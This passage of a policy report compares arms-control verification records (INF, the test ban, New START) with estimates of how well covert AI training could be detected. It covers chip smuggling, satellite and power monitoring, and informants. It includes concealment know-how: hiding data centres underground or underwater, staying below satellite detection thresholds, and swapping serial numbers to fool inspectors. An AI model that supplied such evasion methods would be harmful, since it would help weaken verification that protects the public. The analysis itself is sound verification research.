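The figure of 654 mostly confirms that the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles it had declared. Better evidence against a hidden force came after 1991, when the Soviet army broke up, new states took over some of its bases, and former officers could talk and publish. No secret stock of SS-20s has come to light. Jesse Helms was right that inspections could not settle in 1988 whether a hidden force existed, but the highest estimates now look badly wrong.

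The inspections did turn up smaller problems. The March 1993 report listed six kinds of INF violation, which Hafemeister attributed mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty required missiles and launchers to travel separately. Two SS-12 missiles were found at a base that should no longer have had any. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials stopped Americans from X-raying missiles leaving the Votkinsk plant. The two governments resolved these issues by changing their procedures or correcting the data, and none was militarily significant.

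### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

There was a hidden stock, but of a different missile, the SS-23, which had a range of about 500 km and which the INF Treaty banned. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping SS-23s, and the United States learned for the first time that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them. The Soviet Union had left these 72 missiles out of its declaration. It had declared and destroyed 239 other SS-23s, so the undeclared missiles made up 23 percent of the combined total.

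Moscow said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, and none of the three allies was a party to the treaty. The US arms control agency concluded in September 1991 that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads. American conduct made the legal case less clear. According to Hafemeister, US negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly to avoid discussing the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned and operated jointly with the United States. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the allies on both sides destroyed their missiles between 1991 and 2002, outside the treaty's inspection system.

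This was a plain failure of detection. Inspectors had visited Soviet missile bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but had no right to visit the bases of those countries' own armies. The missiles were discovered because a communist government had fallen. The failure also weakens one of the arguments that the treaty's supporters used in 1988, because Soviet-allied armies were able to keep a banned missile, with crews, bases and maintenance, without US officials noticing, though on a small scale and for less than two years after the treaty took effect.

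### From the first 9M729 tests to the end of the INF Treaty

The most serious violation came long after the 1988 debate and involved the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile fired from a mobile launcher on land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives most of the dates below. Press reports put the missile's first flight tests in about 2008.

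| Date | Event | Years after the first US concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Probably by the mid-2000s | Russia begins secret development | – |
| 2008 | US intelligence notices activity that may break the treaty | 0 |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress | About 3 |
| 2013 | US officials raise the matter with Russia | About 5 |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia | About 6 |
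| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile | About 8 |
| December 2017 | The Trump administration announces military and economic measures | About 9 |
| February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal | About 11 |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends | About 11 |

The early delay was partly technical. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land at any range, if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained in 2018 that Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look legal on its own, so analysts had to connect the two to see a banned weapon. In 1988 Frank Carlucci and Paul Nitze had counted on flight tests to expose cheating. The United States did notice, so Russia's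 method did not disprove their argument, but it made the evidence slower to interpret. Inspectors could not help, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

By 2013, however, the agencies were sure enough for diplomats to confront Moscow. The treaty's dispute commission still did not meet on the issue until November 2016, a month before the apparent deployment. The delay was political, because the Obama administration wanted to bring Russia back into compliance and keep the treaty. In early 2017 James Mattis, Trump's first Secretary of Defense, said the missile would not give Russia a significant military advantage, which gave little reason to hurry, but by October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable".

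Russia first denied that the 9M729 missile existed, then said that its longest flight had been less than 480 km. It displayed a missile canister in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because they could not judge the missile's range from its canister. The United States never published the test data. Stronger public evidence came after the treaty ended. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia was firing the missile at Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 km.

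### What scientists concluded about detecting small tests

Two National Academies panels have reviewed the monitoring claims that senators made in the test ban debate. In 2002 the first concluded that monitors could reliably detect and identify an unmuffled explosion of about 100 tons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, and of 10 tons or less at some sites, including Novaya Zemlya. The panel thought that a cheater could not be confident of hiding a muffled test above 1 or 2 kilotons. In 2012 the second panel lowered that limit, concluding that a country testing on those same continents would have to stay below 1 kiloton, even with perfect muffling, to keep the chance of detection to 10 percent.

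These findings contradict Trent Lott and Jesse Helms, who had warned of hidden tests of 60 or 70 kilotons, but are compatible with the CIA's more limited concern in 1999 about very small Russian tests. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 2012 panel put the muffling factor in hard rock at 20 to 40, well below the highest factor recorded in salt. The panel also thought that a cheater would struggle to predict the factor.

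The monitoring network, which the CTBTO runs, detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). The first, in 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton. But North Korea was not trying to hide its tests, so these detections are little evidence of how well the network would detect a muffled test.

### Accusations against Russia

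In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing its testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. He published no evidence, and many experts were doubtful, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The State Department's 2020 compliance report repeated the accusation but added that the United States did not know "how many, if any" such experiments Russia had conducted in 2019. The following year's report stated flatly that Russian experiments had "created nuclear yield", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

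The State Department repeated the charge in April 2025, and Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, did so again in February 2026. Russia, which withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023, denies it. Nobody outside government can tell whether the firmer wording reflected better evidence, because none of the evidence is public. Any explosions were probably far too small for the international network to identify, so the fact that it has not identified any does not refute the charge.

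### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 DiNanno accused China of carrying out a muffled nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. In 2019 the State Department said only that China "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, and did not call them violations. The department's April 2025 report did not mention Chinese tests of this kind, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing.

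On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at China's Lop Nur test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, as WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reported.

The magnitude alone cannot show what happened. The formula for hard rock gives a yield of about 5 tons for an unmuffled explosion of magnitude 2.75. If China had muffled the explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the yield could have been about 100 to 700 tons, depending partly on whether the factor applies to the yield or to the size of the seismic waves. That range fits DiNanno's "hundreds of tons". But a few tons of chemical explosive or a small earthquake could produce a signal of the same size.

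Others have looked for better evidence:

- The test ban organisation first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. They are compatible, but the first left out something that readers would have wanted to know.
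- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal whose wave pattern could fit an explosion. It cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when only one good station records them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.
- CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in photographs of a tunnel at the site.
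- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, compared the network's data with the wave patterns of past events, which can reveal weaker signals. This turned up 30 events in the wider region over three days, where the official bulletin had one. Most occurred during the day, which suggested mining and other industry. Kitov did not identify any as a nuclear test.

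The Kitov results show why the dispute is hard to settle. Better processing lets monitors detect smaller events, but somebody then has to explain many more of them.

By October 2026 nobody had independently confirmed the accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty would allow short-notice inspections only once it is in force, which still requires ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off chemical explosives and tracer materials in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September to improve its ability to detect muffled tests. A week later, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) described talks about visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, which China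 had reportedly suggested first. Such visits might build trust, but they could not establish what happened at Lop Nur in 2020.

If the test was real, it slightly weakens the argument that tests small enough to hide are useless. Liang notes that the 2012 panel thought tests of between 100 tons and 1 kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs. The US accusation came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. Analysts may have needed that long to reach their conclusion, or officials may have withheld it. The accusation became public in the week New START expired, while the United States was pressing for a new treaty that included China.

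### New START's compliance record

For nine years, New START worked much as its supporters had hoped. American inspectors visited Russian bases, and the State Department reported each year that Russia was in compliance. Both countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them.

The State Department first found Russia in violation in January 2023, for blocking inspections and failing to attend the treaty's commission. It also said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022, because Russia's total was close to the limit and nobody was inspecting. It thought Russia was probably below the limit at the end of the year. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. Russia then stopped sending data on its forces.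 The State Department found no large-scale breach, and judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023 but might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024.

This record partly supports the arguments of both Dianne Feinstein and Christopher Bond. The agencies remained confident that they would notice a large build-up, which was what mattered under Nitze's standard. They could not say whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit, which was Bond's complaint. Inspections might not have settled that either, since ten a year would probably miss a handful of overloaded missiles. Losing inspections and data made the judgments vaguer, as those who compared the treaty with having no treaty had predicted. The 2010 debate had mostly overlooked that Russia could end the inspections while the treaty was still in force.

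New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Trump administration declined to keep observing its limits, saying the treaty did not restrain Russia enough and left out China, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The press also reported that American and Russian negotiators had discussed an informal extension in Abu Dhabi. Asked about this on 17 February, Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

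The United States can still count Russian silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Analysts estimate the warheads from missile tests, knowledge of Russian bases and older data, which will become less useful as Russia changes its forces. Russia is also no longer obliged by the treaty to leave its missiles visible to satellites. The State Department made its last public judgments on the warhead limit while the treaty was in force, and they were already less certain than its earlier ones.

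### Late detection and late response

Whether a response comes in time, as Nitze's standard demands, depends on several delays:

time to notice + time to be sure + time to decide and act < time until the violation matters

US intelligence first had concerns about the 9M729 about eight years before Russia deployed the missile, and the government spent those years on analysis, private protests and meetings. It did not notice the SS-23s until East Germany disclosed them, then reached a formal finding within about a year. More satellites might have helped with the SS-23s but would have done little to speed up the response to the 9M729. In the cases of the false charge about Soviet test yields and the Novaya Zemlya alarm of 1997, the instruments worked, but officials drew the wrong conclusions from the data.

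Garn warned in 1979 about concealment that nobody finds. This record cannot include such cases, so it probably makes monitoring look better than it was. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much can stay hidden. It broke a 1972 convention and employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments did not grasp its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Biological laboratories are easier to disguise than missile bases, though, so this does not imply that a comparable missile force went unnoticed.

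The confidence grades for most provisions are still classified, so outsiders can often tell what happened but not what the agencies had predicted. The SS-20 estimates are known only because someone leaked them.

Even if every grade were known, four treaties would be too few to show whether "high confidence" was justified. An agency whose high-confidence judgments came true 90 percent of the time would be right on all four treaties about 66 percent of the time. At 70 percent, it would still be right on all four about 24 percent of the time. Scoring each provision separately would produce more cases, but judgments about the same treaty would tend to be right or wrong together, because they depend on the same satellites and the same foreign government.

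## What is estimated about detecting covert AI training

No countries have yet agreed to limit the training of AI models, so nobody can check monitoring estimates against a record of compliance. Public estimates come mostly from think tanks and independent researchers, who use satellite images, company records, court cases and press reports. They do not know what intelligence agencies can see, and nobody was trying to hide most of the sites they have studied.

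### What the proposals would limit

Most proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a limit. The strictest is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues put the limit at 10²⁵. Separate proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre put it at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit, but would require licences from 10²⁵.

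The usual unit for AI hardware is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its speed as 0.99 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a realistic speed for training is about 40 percent of that. At this rate, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year.

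*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates about 150. One chip with its share of servers and networking therefore needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The table uses these figures, and its last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of similar size.

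| Training compute | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | What an undisguised site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 1.1 MW | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 11 MW | A building with far more cooling than its size would suggest |
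| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 110 MW | A large complex, probably with its own power lines |

If a treaty set its limit at 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁷, monitors would have to find a shipping container rather than an industrial complex.

Some proposals also limit or register the chips themselves. The draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would set the limit ten times higher. Monitors would only have to establish that the chips existed, not what they were doing, though 16 chips are even easier to hide than 80.

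Limits on what AI systems can do are harder still to monitor from outside, because the evidence is in the model and the research behind it. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China lets the world's stock of chips grow but slows the discovery of better training methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knew of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test them.

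### A year on 10,000 chips

Suppose a state secretly trains a model on 10,000 H100s for a year, at 40 percent of their full speed:

10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is nearly twice the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and about six times its estimate for GPT-4. The leading models of late 2026 have probably used more, so the secret model might not match them. The project would still pass the draft treaty's limit in three days and a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, but it would never reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

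The secret site's chips would draw about 14 megawatts. That is 6 percent of the 237 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates for the computing equipment at one large AI site in Nebraska, which has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s.

Newer hardware would make the project smaller still. By Rahman's figures, 61 racks of Nvidia's GB200, each with 72 chips, could match all 10,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips two years newer than the H100 would cut the project's power from 14 megawatts to about 5.5. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have the computing power of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts by late 2028. At that efficiency, the same training would need only 4.4 megawatts. The best public test of satellite detection found nothing below 10 megawatts, so ordinary progress in chips would be enough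 to bring this project below that level.

Keeping the chips running would be harder to hide. Teague and colleagues note that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, the secret project would have about 1,700 in a year, or nearly five a day, and would need technicians on site and a supply of spare parts.

### Chip sales and smuggling

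Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, and three firms make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think monitors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If that worked, monitors would only have to search for chips that already existed when an agreement began.

Those older chips are the main problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, since no single government is likely to hold all the missing chips. But the bound also assumes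 that the known owners still have their chips, and evidence on smuggling shows that some buyers pass them on.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

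Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips in known cases of alleged smuggling, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. Epoch AI also estimated how many sellers were active in China and how many chips each sold in a year, which gave about 700,000. It then combined the two results.

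The most important input is the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch AI's central guess was 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in the text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Almost 90 percent of the chips in the known cases come from two of them, an indictment of Supermicro employees and press reports about chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips went to China. The two methods share some evidence, so combining them probably produces too narrow a range.

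Other evidence supports the view that the trade was large. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips, although they might have exaggerated. Inspections can also mislead. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen described smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance and put copies of the smuggled servers' serial numbers on other machines.

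The smuggling estimates don't measure secret training. The smugglers hid the chips from American export officials, and most of the buyers probably wanted them for ordinary commercial work. China could declare them all under an agreement. But the estimates show how uncertain a starting count of chips would be. The high end of Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100s above the low end, a difference large enough for 130 projects like the one in the example.

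A government could also hide chips that it bought legally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that new American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, a successor to the H100. It warns that the United States has little leverage to audit them once they are in China. The training might also take place outside China. According to the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, the White House has said that a Chinese company trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. Sales records can therefore show who bought many chips, but they are weak evidence of where the chips are now or what they are being used for.

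### Construction, cooling and electricity

A data centre turns its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the best visible clue to what it is. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. It then counts the cooling units and fans in sharper images and uses a model to convert the count into an estimate of computing power. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the real cooling capacity may be twice or half the model's figure, so an analyst who counted every fan correctly could still be unable to tell a 7-megawatt site from a 28-megawatt one.

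This work usually begins with a tip from the news, a permit or an existing database. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. The figure is low partly because Epoch AI chose to study only the largest and most visible sites, so it is not an estimate of what a determined intelligence agency would find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that images are valuable because they can be used to check permits and company statements. A government hiding a site would presumably publish neither, and analysts would have to search without a tip.

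Joshua Clymer, an independent researcher cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, tested whether a computer program could recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, as the size above which satellites can reliably detect data centres, but they acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis. Four small sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail, and nobody had disguised the buildings in the test.

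Images also produce false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and probably more. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which could draw up to 500 megawatts. Even if a data centre is correctly identified, a photograph of its roof cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

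Researchers disagree about how large a site a state could hide. Rahman writes that a data centre big enough for frontier training would take up too much space and use too much power to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but do not think monitors could rule it out. They are even less confident that monitors could rule out a hidden site with 10,000. Rahman also finds that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites, which would make searching for big buildings less effective.

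A state might hide a data centre underground, and Scher and Thiergart note that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to tell it from anything else. Teague and colleagues examined the seabed and found that heat from a submerged site would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water, and that underwater microphones would do only slightly better. But construction would be conspicuous, since only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, whose hulls require skills similar to those needed for a submerged data centre, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships. Repairs would also be a serious obstacle. Teague and colleagues concluded that a state would more likely build underground or disguise a site as a factory.

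Electricity records could also help detect covert training, because AI training uses nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while offices and shops use less at night. A steady 14-megawatt load with no obvious cause would be worth investigating, although cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and some factories have equally steady loads. A 0.1-megawatt site would not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

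Scher and colleagues point out in their draft treaty that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more easily. But the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, and a government that hides a data centre can falsify its electricity bills. It could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart observe that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, more than enough for 100,000 H100s. Analysts would then have to find a secret power plant, which might be easier to see than the data centre.

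### Staff, informants and intercepted messages

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. An intelligence service could watch a group of that size and might notice if many of them changed jobs, moved to the same city or stopped publishing. But the same pattern could appear if a company hired them for lawful work and wanted to protect its commercial secrets. A team of 20 might attract no attention. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment.

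This signal is also getting weaker. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A government can copy such systems without recruiting anyone.

Informants can reveal the purpose of a site, which satellites cannot. Scher suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum for the informant's family could also help. But generous rewards would tempt people to exaggerate or invent a secret project, and Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs can reliably screen people.

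The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. If each person has, for illustration, an independent 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, then with 200 people the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, in one year and 95 percent over three. With 20 people, it is about 10 percent in one year and 26 percent over three. Each person's chance would be lower in a country where people caught leaking faced prison or worse. Automating the research would help a government keep it secret because fewer people would need to know about it.

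Intercepted messages might reveal orders for equipment, recruitment or an official's instructions. Financial records could show payments for rented chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that the suppliers of other specialised data-centre parts may hold useful documents. These sources could expose even a small project if someone was careless, because they depend on what people write or buy, not on the size of the building. They could also mislead, since an ordinary data centre needs much the same equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten did not estimate the smallest project that interception could find, because careful concealment can remove the evidence altogether.

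*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and may weaken the security of electronic communications, making human sources more important. If so, the most useful signals of covert training will come from human sources, and these are the hardest to quantify.

### The published estimates

Most of the estimates published in 2025 and 2026 are about hidden chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS made the earliest estimate in the table, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. Epoch AI reports both estimates and used part of Grunewald and Fist's method for its own, so the three smuggling estimates are not independent.

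| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist: chips smuggled to China in 2024 | Number of sellers multiplied by sales per seller | 140,000 chips (90% range 20,000 to 800,000) |
| Zakaria: total smuggled through 2025 | Extension of the CNAS estimate | 452,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI: total smuggled through 2025 | Combination of diversion cases and resale in China | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
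| Koopmanschap and Barten: chips nobody can trace | World production minus chips with known or traceable owners | About a million |
| AI Futures Project: chips China could divert before a deal | Model of a competent one-year effort | 0.1 to 1.4% of world AI compute (80% range) |
| Clymer: data centres visible to satellites | Computer recognition of known sites | All above 10 MW, none below |

The AI Futures Project's figure is the only one about a government preparing to cheat on an agreement. It applies if China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carries out the project's recommended policies competently. The range covers what China could acquire without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The discussion of the project's *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. For that to be 1.4 percent of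 the total or less, the world would need over 100 million by then, about five times as many as at the end of 2025.

In the same discussion, the project says that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", which puzzled at least one reader. The two statements can both be true if the estimate covers the diversion of the chips but not the later search for the covert project that uses them. The figure would then estimate how much China could hide at the start, but not how long it would stay hidden. The project says that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

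None of the estimates in the table gives the chance that a government would discover a secret project within a year, or how long discovery would take. Rahman notes that the risk of exposure builds up the longer a project runs, but does not estimate how fast. For the 10,000 chips in the example, the public evidence supports only a rough judgment. Satellites could probably see an undisguised site that used H100s, but might well miss a disguised site or one with newer chips.

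No US agency appears to have published an estimate of how well it could detect covert AI training. The Institute for Progress has recommended that intelligence agencies develop their own means of finding large foreign stocks of AI chips and learning how foreign competitors use them, much as they already track nuclear material. The agencies may already have such means, but any assessment would almost certainly be secret.

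### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

Optimists argue that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, according to Rodriguez and Cox's account of the AI Futures Project's plan. On this view, a secret project relying on smuggled chips would gain little because it could not keep up with open projects. Rahman is also hopeful, despite the problem of scattered sites, and thinks chip registries, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make secret training detectable again.

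The remaining 1 percent is still large. By Epoch AI's figures, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1 percent is 220,000. Running at 40 percent of full speed for a year, those chips could perform about 2.75 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than 40 times the estimate for GPT-5 and above every limit in the proposals. No government could easily gather all of them, because they are scattered among many owners and countries, but a twentieth would be enough for the example.

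Both sides can therefore accept the same figures. A cheater hiding 1 percent of the world's computing power is probably tolerable if the danger is that it overtakes everyone else, since that depends on its share of the total. But 1 percent may be far too much if a model above a certain level is dangerous whoever has the lead, because the risk then depends on the absolute amount of computing power. The optimists' argument is stronger for an agreement that lets open projects continue to grow, as the AI Futures Project's would, than for one that stops them.

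Better training methods could undermine either kind of agreement. One critic of *AI 2040* argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another reader answered that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing, so most of it would still require chips that monitors can look for. In the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) concludes more generally that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it, so the number of actors with a reason to acquire it keeps growing.

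Detection depends heavily on how fast the number of chips needed to train a model falls. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods now become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 8,000 H100s a year to train would take about 890 two years later. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes a strict one would, the model would still take about 3,600. Satellites can't reliably detect a site with either number of chips, but 3,600 chips need four times as much power as 890, and probably more people.

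The uncertainty extends beyond technical progress. A War on the Rocks analysis that borrows methods from arms control examines what monitors would have to observe, what secrets this would expose, and whether they would detect a breach soon enough for the warning to be useful. It assumes that the governments already want restraint, and cautions that verification cannot create that interest.

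## What the Senate record implies for estimates about AI limits

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each country declares its advanced AI chips and lets inspectors visit the data centres that hold them. Before voting, senators ask the intelligence agencies whether China could secretly break the limit.

Such a limit would be close to what developers already use. The discussion thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but the strongest may have used more. At the training speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in less than ten months and 100,000 in about 29 days.

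### What each view would ask for

A senator who cared only about significant cheating would want to know the smallest violation that matters and how much warning of it the agencies could give. The size of that violation depends heavily on the limit. In a year, 10,000 hidden H100s would exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP by 25 percent. That would resemble a Soviet test slightly above the 150-kiloton limit, because the cheater could legally train a model with almost as much compute. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same project would use 125 times the allowed compute. If only a tenfold violation of the higher limit mattered, the agencies would have to find about 80,000 H100s drawing 110 megawatts, which would be much easier than finding 10,000.

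The warning time may be short and may shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need only 5.74 months. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed after 18.9 months costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts, but the mechanism is plausible.

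It would also lower the chance of detecting a secret project in time. Suppose monitors have a 60 percent chance of finding a project within 12 months, and their chance of finding it in any given month, if they haven't already, is constant. With the same methods, their chance of finding it within 5.74 months is 1 − 0.4^(5.74/12), or about 35 percent. Governments then need time to confirm the finding and respond. US officials took about five years to raise the 9M729 missile with Russia after intelligence agencies first noticed suspicious activity.

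Jesse Helms would presumably have asked how many chips China already had, and the public evidence is not precise enough to say. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. The chips used remotely are in other countries, so a treaty between the United States and China might not cover them.

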